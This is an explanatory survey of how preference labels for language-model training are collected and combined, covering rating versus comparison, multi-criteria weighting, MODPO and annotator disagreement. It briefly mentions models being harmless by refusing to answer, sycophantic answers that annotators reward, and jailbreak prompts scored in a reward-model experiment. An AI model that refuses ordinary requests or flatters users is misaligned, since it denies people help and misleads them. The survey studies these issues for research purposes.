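Ratings could replace comparisons if judging an answer alone measured the same thing as judging it beside another. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether it does. Alpaca-7B, an early open model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated 24,600 answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7, and separately compared 46,500 pairs. Mechanical Turk workers also rated and compared the answers in 500 of these pairs, with four workers for each judgement.

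The researchers turned ratings into rankings by comparing the scores, so a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied. They then checked whether the direct comparison had given the same result.

| Judge | Same result | Tie under one method only | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.6% | 45.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42.0% | 49.1% | 8.9% |

Ratings and rankings thus disagreed on nearly 60 percent of pairs for both people and the model. For GPT-4, they disagreed a little less often, on 50 percent of pairs.

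Most of these disagreements are mild, because one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This will happen often when a scale has seven grades and most answers get similar ones. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one 66 percent of the time for people and 62 percent for GPT-3.5.

The human figures also mix the effect of the method with differences between people, because 13 workers gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons. Workers who all made comparisons also disagreed a good deal. A fourth worker matched the majority of three others 62.7 percent of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same count, the ratings matched the rankings 63.1 percent of the time. That second figure compares two majority votes, which should match somewhat more often than one worker matches a majority. The method therefore probably matters, but the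 study can't show that any one person would reverse a judgement when switching from one method to the other.

Another check by Bansal and colleagues better isolates the effect of seeing a rival answer. Judges saw both answers together but still scored each from 1 to 7, the same scale used for the separate scores. The order of the two answers differed from their order under separate scoring in 58 percent of 500 pairs. Ties and ordinary noise inflate this figure too.

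How people evaluated the answers also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. Each picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and people judged the picks against answers from an OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the reward model trained on ratings raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 points and the one trained on rankings raised it by 11.2. When people rated answers separately, the gains were 5 and 4.3 points, respectively.

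Win rates in DPO research may therefore overstate how well methods trained on comparisons perform. If so, KTO's results are more impressive, though its labels also came from comparisons.

### Why a rival changes the judgement

Psychologists found such reversals long before anyone trained language models on preferences. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more. The difference among students who saw only one was weak by itself, but the change between seeing both and seeing one was highly significant.

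Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries therefore counts for little until students can compare it with a second dictionary's. In a later experiment, Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when they judged the sets separately.

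A language model's answers also have both kinds of qualities. A reader can spot a typing error or a rude tone in a single answer, but will find it harder to notice that a list of a drug's side effects leaves out an important one unless another answer includes it. On this account, same-prompt comparisons record information that ratings of single answers tend to miss.

Comparisons of answers to different prompts may also miss what an answer leaves out. A judge can't use a reply about a scratching dog to spot what is missing from a reply about chili, so they must assess each almost as if it stood alone. Comparing answers to the same prompt hides how good they are in absolute terms, but it makes their completeness and accuracy easier to judge. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

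Knowing the usual range of a quality can also help people judge an option they see alone. In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced two CD players. One had less distortion (0.003 percent against 0.01) and the other held more discs. Students who saw both would pay more for the one with less distortion, but students who saw one at a time would pay more for the one that held more discs. The reversal disappeared when Hsee told students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 percent. People who rate answers might likewise do better if they see examples of answers rated 2 and 6 on the same task.

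### Recent evidence for each side

Comparisons have produced more agreement than ratings when the same people used both methods. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five dimensions, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and compared 612 pairs of them on every dimension. Agreement among the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when the rankings came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings. The researchers report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of judgements from each method.

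Comparisons may also be quicker. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people compared artworks much faster than they rated them. The study had only five raters, though, and comparing raised agreement for some of them and lowered it for others.

The case for ratings is that a judge who has to choose between two about equally good answers must look for some difference and may settle on a trivial one. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open language models as judges. They rewrote the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. This reversed 35 percent of the direct comparisons but only 9 percent of the verdicts based on separate scores.

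In a second test, judges were supposed to assess only whether the answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. Judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2 to 7 percent when comparing them, even though ties were allowed.

However, these judges were all language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and human experts may be harder to distract. A method that produces so many ties may also overlook small but real differences. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores can miss subtle differences and that raters use scales differently. They think scores suit tasks with a definite standard, such as following instructions or getting facts right.

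One argument for ratings is that no number of comparisons shows whether a painting, or an answer, is good. Zhao and colleagues accept this. They used comparisons to order the paintings and the ratings on which experts agreed most to set the scale. Two methods of calculating the final scores then gave nearly identical results, whereas their results differed much more without the ratings.

The same combination is possible for language models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons with added labels of good, normal or bad. The labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1 point, depending on the size of the model. When the average includes a fourth benchmark, which the researchers distrust because its questions may have leaked into training data, accuracy fell slightly for three of the four model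 sizes. But benchmarks for reward models mostly test whether a model can rank answers to the same prompt, so scores depend little on whether it can tell if an answer is good.

### Asking how much better an answer is

Judges can also compare two answers and state how much better one is. This records the strength of the preference, but not the level of quality of either answer. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that a developer needs to know the strength of preferences to choose between models. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two harmless answers. The second wins two comparisons out of three, but most people would prefer the first.

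Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only data on which answer won can always find the best model among those available. DPO's guarantee of the best policy still holds under its idealized assumptions, but they reject one of them, that the size of each reward gap can be inferred from how often people choose one answer over the other. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and just as many would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, but the second choice matters far more.

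The researchers report that the loss rose on 27 of 100 held-out comparisons during one DPO run, which they take as evidence that real models also trade quality on some prompts for quality on others. But noisy labels could explain much of this, because a model that learns the majority's taste will fit many individual labels less well.

To measure strength of preference, five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one in more than 25,000 pairs. This took them roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing the better answer. One labeller valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures at 6.34. A slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13.

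The training loss for a pair is then

( r̂(better) − r̂(worse) − w )²

where w is the stated amount. Unlike DPO's loss on a pair with a single label, this one is zero once the gap equals w, and the normalising term still cancels. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data of this kind, training on the resulting rewards always finds the best available model. Level is therefore unnecessary for this purpose, even when a model has to trade one prompt against another.

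On new pairs, the implicit rewards from this method predicted the stated amounts with 56 percent less squared error than those from DPO. This test favors the method, since DPO was not trained on the amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark based on preferences.

Hsee's dictionary experiment raises a deeper worry, because which dictionary people would pay more for reversed when they judged the two separately instead of together. Labellers see the two answers to a prompt together, but they price the medical correction and the improved style on separate occasions. The trade-off between prompts depends on those prices being consistent.

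Simpler labels, such as "slightly better" and "clearly better", don't involve money but need a rule for turning words into numbers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the grades equally by default. In an experiment with reward models, *ResponseRank* (2025) found that using such labels raised accuracy on one benchmark by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points. The paper suggests that people's reports of preference strength are noisy and that too few pairs had different grades.

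*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that record which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference, without assigning numbers. The comparisons may come from different prompts. Training treats the reward gap in the weaker comparison as a minimum for the gap in the stronger one. The normalising term Z(x) cancels within each gap, so DPO can learn from these judgements across prompts without estimating it.

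## One label for several criteria: helpfulness, safety and other qualities

People who rate or compare answers usually report one overall verdict, even if they weighed several qualities to reach it. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) observes that ordinary preference data often compress different reasons into a single comparison. The number of those reasons that researchers can recover from a large set of comparisons depends mainly on whether they know which criteria the judge used.

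### A reward made of weighted criteria

The simplest model of a judge with several criteria is a weighted sum. If c₁ is the helpfulness of a response and c₂ is its safety, the reward is

r(x, y) = w₁ · c₁(x, y) + w₂ · c₂(x, y)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights the judge gives to the two criteria. Further criteria add further terms. The reward gap between two responses is then the weighted sum of their differences in helpfulness and safety.

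Suppose two judges, Ines and Paul, give every answer the same scores from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and safety. Ines gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and Paul does the reverse. They compare a detailed and a vague answer to a question about bathroom mould. They also compare two answers to a question about sleeping tablets, one that states a dose and one that refers the reader to a pharmacist.

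| Pair | Difference in helpfulness | Difference in safety | Reward gap for Ines | Reward gap for Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mould: detailed minus vague | +3 | +1 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| Tablets: dose minus referral | +3 | −4 | +0.9 | −1.9 |

Ines and Paul both prefer the detailed answer about mould. It is better on both criteria, so their choice doesn't show how they weight the two. On sleeping tablets, Ines prefers the answer that gives the dose, and Paul prefers the referral. If her two weights add up to one, Ines's choice implies that her weight for helpfulness is above 0.57, where a 3-point gain in helpfulness offsets a 4-point loss in safety.

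Other conflicts narrow the range. If Ines would also give up 4 points of safety for 2 of helpfulness, but not 3 points of safety for 1 of helpfulness, her weight lies between 0.67 and 0.75. Real choices are noisy, so researchers would need many more of them and would fit the weights statistically, as they fit a reward model.

### When overall choices reveal the weights

This works if someone has scored the answers on the right criteria, the judge's weights stay the same, and the pairs include enough different conflicts between criteria. Only the differences between the two answers matter, so they can share a prompt. Comparing answers to different prompts could supply more varied differences, but it wouldn't add a new kind of information about the weights.

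If the criteria are known, even harder versions of the problem have a solution. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) proves that a finite number of questions can recover two people's values at once, without a record of who gave which answer. But these questions ask which trade-offs would leave a person exactly indifferent, and the questioner can design them freely. A developer with a fixed stock of model answers can't design such questions freely.

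If the criteria are unknown, the weights have no definite value. Ines's reward is 0.7 times helpfulness plus 0.3 times safety, which equals 0.5 times their sum plus 0.2 times their difference (helpfulness minus safety). Someone could call the sum "merit" and the difference "boldness" and describe Ines as a judge who cares about those two qualities. Both descriptions predict the same choice on every pair, so we can't tell them apart from Ines's choices, however many we collect.

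The weights may also change with the prompt. If Ines weighs safety more heavily in medical questions than in household ones, researchers can estimate two sets of weights, as long as they know which questions are medical and have enough comparisons of each kind. But if the weights could change freely between prompts, one comparison per prompt would reveal very little about them, because whenever the criteria conflict, some weighting can explain either choice.

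DPO often doesn't need the weights. It needs only the total reward, so with enough data it can train the right policy for Ines without separating helpfulness from safety. The missing weights matter when a developer wants to adjust the balance later, or when helpfulness and safety rarely conflict in the data. If every training pair resembled the one about mould, Ines and Paul would make nearly the same choices, and the trained policy's answer to a question about sleeping tablets would depend on how the network happened to generalize.

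### What judges do when criteria conflict

Many developers now have a language model compare answers using a list of criteria, often without saying how to weigh the criteria. According to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), such a list justifies a winner only if every weighting it allows favours the same answer. If the weight of helpfulness can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the gap between the two answers about sleeping tablets ranges from −1.9 to +0.9, so neither answer wins without a further assumption.

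Pan and colleagues tested whether models respect this limit. They told six open-weight models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, and instructed them to name an answer the winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. All six did so correctly when the criteria didn't conflict. On 1,345 pairs where the criteria did conflict, they still named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the 577 cases where a model named the same winner after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, that winner was always better on more criteria than the other answer. In effect, the models gave all the criteria equal weight, although the instructions forbade this.

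Models using step-by-step reasoning broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a weighting that the developer left out. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged actual answers by criteria without stated trade-offs, it failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8 percent of 400 conflicts. Labels from such judges therefore depend on weights that no developer specified.

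People's overall choices seem to follow from the scores they give on separate criteria. Pan and colleagues studied MultiPref, a dataset in which people rate answers on separate criteria and on overall quality. They looked at pairs in which a rater's own scores put one answer ahead on some criteria and behind on none. Raters preferred the other answer overall only 0.6 percent of the time. This figure may be too low, because raters may have adjusted their scores to match their overall choice. When the researchers instead used the average of other raters' scores, the overall choice went against the scores in 28.8 percent of the same 2,707 comparisons. People thus differ in how they score each criterion as well as in how they weigh the criteria.

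### Datasets with separate scores

Researchers don't have to infer criteria from overall choices if they ask about each one. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected the same five scores for responses from stronger models. The correlation of each of the other qualities with helpfulness was:

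| Quality | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

These correlations depend partly on which answers were compared, so they don't measure how much each quality matters to annotators. *HelpSteer2* attributes the lower figure for coherence to the stronger models, which nearly always write coherently. When answers hardly differ in a quality, it can't decide many comparisons, however much people care about it. The high figure for correctness is also hard to interpret, because if the more correct answer is almost always the more helpful one, few pairs show which quality annotators would choose when the two conflict.

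*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a much larger dataset, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to collect detailed feedback at a scale that people could not provide. Four models from a pool of 17 answered each of its 63,967 instructions, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 saw all four answers to an instruction together and had to give a reason for each score. It also gave every answer an overall score without seeing the other three.

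The researchers trained one reward model on the average of the four criteria scores and another on the overall score, adding the same human data to both. The model trained on averages predicted human choices correctly 71.0 percent of the time across four test sets, compared with 69.9 percent for the other. About three quarters of the difference came from one test set, where the figures were 65.2 and 62.0 percent. Cui and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish: the separate criteria may have made the scores more precise, and seeing four answers together may have made GPT-4 more consistent.

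Averaging also combines the criteria into one number again, with equal weights. An answer that scores 5 for truthfulness and 1 for helpfulness gets the same average as one that scores 3 for both. The separate scores remain in the dataset, so another developer can weight them differently, but a reward model trained on the averages learns only the combined score.

### How LLM-jp-4 combines its criteria

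For LLM-jp-4, the Japanese and English models trained without reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues combined the criteria even earlier. The instructions for judging helpfulness list usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity, but the judge model returns a single score from 1 to 10. The instructions don't weight the six qualities, so the judge model has to balance them itself.

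The judge scores safety on a separate scale from 1 to 5, and only for answers to a separate set of safety prompts. These prompts supply 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs for the smaller model, or less than 1 percent. No answer receives both a helpfulness score and a safety score, so no pair shows how the two compare when they conflict.

The safety scale does contain a clear rule for trade-offs. An answer with any safety violation should get a 1 or a 2, however useful the rest of it is. An answer without a violation should get a 3, a 4 or a 5, depending on its usefulness and other qualities.

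This order is lost when the researchers turn the scores into pairs. A safety pair qualifies if the better answer scores above 3 and the worse one scores at least 1 point lower. A safe answer with a score of 5 may therefore beat a dangerous one with a score of 1, or an equally safe one with a minor flaw and a score of 4. DPO receives the same kind of label in both cases, and the label doesn't show whether the answers differed in safety.

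In the preceding stage, supervised fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues had a judge score each response from 1 to 5 separately for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. They kept only responses that scored 5 on every criterion, so they didn't need to weight them. This works for selecting examples to imitate, but it can't rank two answers that fall short in different ways.

### Multi-objective DPO

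*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which adapts DPO to use a separate label for each criterion. The developer picks a weight for each criterion and trains the policy to maximize the weighted sum of rewards under the usual penalty.

With helpfulness and safety as the criteria, the developer first fits a reward model, r_s, to the safety labels. The policy then learns from the helpfulness labels. The loss for one comparison is

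−log σ( [ r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) − w_s · ( r_s(chosen) − r_s(rejected) ) ] / w_h )

where r̂ is the implicit reward and w_s and w_h are the weights of safety and helpfulness. "Chosen" means chosen for helpfulness. The implicit reward now represents the whole weighted sum. Subtracting the safety part and dividing by w_h leaves the gap in helpfulness, which is the quantity the labels measure. As in DPO, the normalising term cancels because both answers share a prompt.

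Suppose both weights are 0.5 and 73 percent of judges find the answer that gives a dose of sleeping tablets more helpful than the referral, which implies a helpfulness gap of 1. The safety reward model scores that answer 2 points lower than the referral. DPO on the helpfulness labels alone would settle at an implicit reward gap of 1 in favour of the dose. MODPO would settle at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so training makes the referral more probable relative to the dose.

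A simpler method applies the DPO loss to both sets of labels and takes a weighted sum of the two losses. This averages the win probabilities instead of the rewards. In the example, the gap would settle at −0.3. If the dose were so dangerous that the safety gap grew from 2 points to 10, the gap would move only to −0.55, whereas MODPO would move it to −4.5. Once nearly every judge finds the referral safer, the labels can hardly become more lopsided, so mixing them understates severe problems. MODPO can use a larger gap, but only if its safety reward model has learned the right size, which is hard to infer from nearly unanimous labels.

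Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained policies with six different weightings. With two existing reward models as the judges, MODPO balanced the criteria at least as well as RLHF with a weighted reward. It did better than mixing the losses and better than averaging the network weights of two DPO models, one for each criterion. RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily be harmless by refusing to answer.

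On long questions with a reference text, MODPO also did better than RLHF at combining overall preference with relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. Training one policy with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours on the safety task and 9.4 on the long questions, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for RLHF. No people judged the results, and on the long questions the reward models used in training also scored the results.

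MODPO keeps the criteria separate but doesn't learn how people weigh them, so the developer must supply the weights. It also assumes that a weighted sum of the criteria describes what people want. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that each new set of weights requires a new policy, although the developer can reuse the reward models for the other criteria.

Separate labels also take more work, because each criterion adds another judgement for every pair. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces this work by choosing both which pairs to label and which criterion to use. For a given pair, every label moves the policy along the same line, towards one answer or the other, so the criterion affects only which way the policy moves and how far. The method selects the labels expected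 to change the policy most. If the policy implies a 70 percent chance that an answer wins, and a small model trained on earlier labels predicts a 30 percent chance that it wins on safety and 65 percent on helpfulness, a safety label is more useful. The method also favours pairs unlike those already labelled for that criterion.

With 1,800 labels on helpfulness and harmlessness, this raised the lower of a 9-billion-parameter model's two rewards to 6.74, compared with 5.43 when the researchers picked the questions at random. With four or five criteria, average rewards of about 70 to 80 improved by less than a point. Vu and colleagues also found that discarding all pairs on which criteria conflict can make the policy worse. This is plausible because, on these pairs, separate labels contain information that an overall choice would hide.

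### Looking for criteria in overall choices

Most datasets contain only overall choices, so it would be useful to extract the criteria behind those choices. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. A reward model typically turns a prompt and response into a few thousand numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them. The researchers wanted to replace this sum with many, each measuring a different aspect of preference.

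They took about 550,000 comparisons and subtracted the features of each rejected response from those of the chosen one. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction defines a separate reward. To adapt the rewards to a particular user or criterion, the method gives more weight to the directions that best predict a few example comparisons.

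One test covered five qualities, including humour, scientific rigour and user-friendliness, with five example comparisons for each. The table shows how often the combined rewards, which use features from two existing reward models, predicted the preferred answer.

| Method | Features from Gemma 2B | Features from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained reward, no examples | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions (uniform) | 84.8% | 82.3% |
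| 100 random directions (Gaussian) | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The principal components did best, but random directions produced up to 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained with the Gemma features. Much of the improvement therefore came from the five examples, in which the judge had applied a known criterion. When an ordinary language model supplied the features, the gains over a trained reward were 9.4 and 6.7 percent, according to the paper's results. The paper also reports these gains as 7.8 and 26 percent, but in its results those are the gains over random directions.

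Which response was chosen has little influence on the directions. The calculation multiplies each difference by itself, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes only the average difference, which the method subtracts. The directions mostly describe how answers vary in the features of an existing model. They also don't correspond neatly to human criteria, since with the Gemma features the same direction best predicted both humour and user-friendliness. The method is a good way to adapt a reward model with very few examples, but it doesn't show that overall choices reveal the criteria behind them.

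### Whether preferences capture values

Some critics think that even a perfect record of preferences would be the wrong thing to learn from. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference is a "thin" concept because it records only that one option is better than another. It calls values such as honesty, health and beauty "thick" because they also describe what makes something good. Without knowing why people prefer an option, a system is unlikely to extend their preferences to new situations in ways they would endorse.

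Separate scores for honesty and helpfulness partly answer this criticism, but Tan and colleagues don't think that treating values as features of a reward goes far enough. Someone judging whether a research paper is novel has to compare it with what the field already knows, and someone judging whether an action is helpful has to work out what the other person is trying to achieve. A score from 1 to 5 records the result of this reasoning but not how to repeat it in a new case.

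Using a weighted sum also assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Tan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one would risk severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. Someone may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If people who see two answers this way have to choose one, their choice is recorded as a preference they don't have. Even if they can label the pair a "tie", the label doesn't show whether they found the answers equally good or couldn't compare them.

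They propose modelling decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options by each value, then weigh the values against one another where they can, and then decide. The second stage can use a weighted sum, but it can also put one value strictly before another, as LLM-jp-4's safety scale does, or leave some options unranked.

This criticism applies most strongly to attempts to learn values from choices alone, which Tan and colleagues say may not contain enough information. DPO starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text about how people use words like "honest" and "helpful", so the model doesn't have to learn these concepts from scratch. But the comparisons still need to indicate which concept mattered, and an overall choice often doesn't.

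### Whether more data can repair a binary label

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) makes the stronger claim that each choice is "a lossy projection of an infinite-dimensional preference manifold onto a binary signal" and that no amount of data can make up for the loss, because the criteria depend on one another and on the situation. For instance, the right amount of detail depends on the reader's expertise, which also affects what counts as helpful and as concise. The paper offers this as a theoretical position, without a proof or new experiments.

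Binary labels can reveal how a person weighs several criteria. A single choice by Ines is consistent with a wide range of weights, but further choices narrow that range, as long as the criteria are known and the weights stay fixed. Many votes on one pair also reveal the strength of a preference. DPO can still learn when the criteria depend on each other, because it doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum. If the criteria are unknown, however, more overall choices don't help, because different sets of criteria can predict the same choices.

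That loss comes from not asking judges about each criterion separately. If they label one answer about sleeping tablets as more helpful and the other as safer, the two labels reveal a conflict that an overall choice would hide, even though each label is still binary and both answers share a prompt. The missing information can therefore be collected by asking different questions about the same pairs.

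Cheng's main example is sycophancy. Annotators sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user to a correct one, and collecting more of their choices will reinforce this bias. The problem comes from a systematic error in the judgements, not from their binary form, and a separate label for factual accuracy could expose it. Cheng's remedy also uses binary labels. Judges identify what is wrong with an answer, such as a factual error, a safety violation or a contradiction. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may not fit this approach.

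Marking errors does have one advantage over comparing answers criterion by criterion, because a judge can mark a single answer as unsafe. A same-prompt comparison for safety shows only which answer is safer, and both may be dangerous. This matters if the developer wants the most helpful answer among those that are safe enough, since that rule depends on how safe each answer is. Comparisons are enough for maximizing a weighted sum of the criteria, because adding the same amount to the safety score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer has the highest sum.

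## Annotators who want different things

Even if each person's preferences were simple, a developer would still have to combine many people's preferences. DPO fits a single reward to everyone's pooled, anonymous choices. That reward depends both on how many people prefer each answer and on how often people choose against their own preference.

Suppose 60 percent of people get 1 more point of reward from answer A than from answer B, and the other 40 percent get 4 more points from B than from A. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 point. If everyone chooses without error, 60 percent of the labels still favor A, and DPO makes A more probable relative to B. The labels would be the same if the minority got 0.1 or 400 more points from B.

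The outcome changes if each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. People in the majority prefer A only slightly, so they pick it 73 percent of the time, while people in the minority pick it 2 percent of the time. The labels reflect how weak the majority's preference is, because its members often pick B. A wins 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.018, or about 45 percent, of the labels, so DPO now favours B.

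But noise only partly reveals how strong a preference is. The fitted reward gap is 0.22 for B, much less than the true average of 1. If the minority gained 40 points from B instead of 4, A's share of the labels would barely change, because the minority already picks B almost every time. If the majority gained 2 points from A instead of 1, A would win 54 percent of the labels, even though B would still be better by 0.4 on average. Noise can also mislead, because a careful annotator with a mild preference may produce the same labels as a careless one with a strong preference.

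### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything, such as the annotator's identity, that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly benefits most users and badly harms the few who need it.

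The researchers prove that a reward fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers when a randomly chosen person makes each comparison.

The proof rests on a simple property of the best-fitting rewards. For every answer a,

Σ_c σ( r̂(a) − r̂(c) ) = Σ_c P(a beats c)

where r̂ is the fitted reward and both sums run over all the other answers c. The left side is the number of wins the rewards predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. If the prediction were too low, raising a's reward would improve the fit. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins and therefore more actual ones. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer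 any score.

If people choose without error, an answer's Borda count is also its average percentile across people's individual rankings, so someone who finds it slightly better than the rest counts the same as someone who finds it vastly better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards still usually rank answers by their average value when people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, as random noise might. The ranking can go wrong when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, such as those about the Pell Grant.

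They also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. The theorem covers comparisons between any two items, so comparing answers to different prompts doesn't get around it. Cross-prompt comparisons could help if everyone placed the same value on certain answers and the developer knew those values, because other answers could then be measured against them. But choices alone can't show that people agree on those values.

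The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to win can vote for terrible answers over A's closest rival, which lowers the rival's count.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to DPO, whose implicit rewards follow the Borda count measured against the answers in the dataset. In one of their examples, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones:

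| Summary | Value to long-summary group | Value to short-summary group | Value to medium-summary group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. However, they beat each of the other two just 50.3 percent of the time, so DPO would favor them only slightly.

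The Borda count also depends on which other answers the developer included. In another example, increasing the share of a third answer from 2 to 4 percent reverses DPO's ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that training on preferences applies a particular voting rule even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

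A different loss can sometimes do better. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) replace the usual logarithmic loss with a binary classification loss and prove that this recovers the average ordering under assumptions they call mild. In tests with simulated people, disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12 to 8 percent. The assumptions must exclude cases like the 60 to 40 split without errors, where nothing in the labels shows that B is better on average.

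### Two questions mixed in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested for hidden context in Anthropic's dialogues, where some labels mark the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets of labels gets no input showing which criterion the annotator used. The conflict between the criteria matters most for jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, because the harmful answer is often the more helpful one.

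The researchers trained one reward model on each kind of label and one on both. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak above a safe one.

| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct on new helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

One remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range indicates that people would disagree about the answer. One version of the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness labels without being given any information about it. The text of the prompt and answer explained 89 percent of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone, 77 percent with harmlessness labels alone and only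 53 percent with both.

A cautious developer can judge each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. With another version of the method, this reduced the share of jailbreaks on which the harmful answer scored higher to 13.4 percent. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, 2 points lower than with the ordinary reward model. Judging answers by their average score instead raised the share of jailbreaks on which the harmful answer scored higher to 32.1 percent, which is worse than with the ordinary model.

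The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them. The conflict it used would also have been easy to avoid, because Anthropic had kept the two kinds of labels separate and a developer could combine them with a method such as MODPO. Comparing replies to different prompts would not reveal which question the annotator had in mind.

### Why two answers hide the groups and three reveal them

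Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that if a dataset doesn't record which group each person belongs to, the groups can't be inferred from any number of choices when each person makes only one choice between two answers.

Their proof uses two groups of equal size with opposite tastes. Suppose one group likes formal answers and the other dislikes them just as much. If the first group picks the more formal answer with probability p, the second picks it with probability 1 − p, so across both groups the more formal answer wins exactly half the time. This holds for every pair and every strength of preference. The labels look the same as if nobody cared about formality. They would also look the same if people saw no difference between the answers but had to pick one, a possibility that *What Does Disagreement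 Mean?* (2026) examines.

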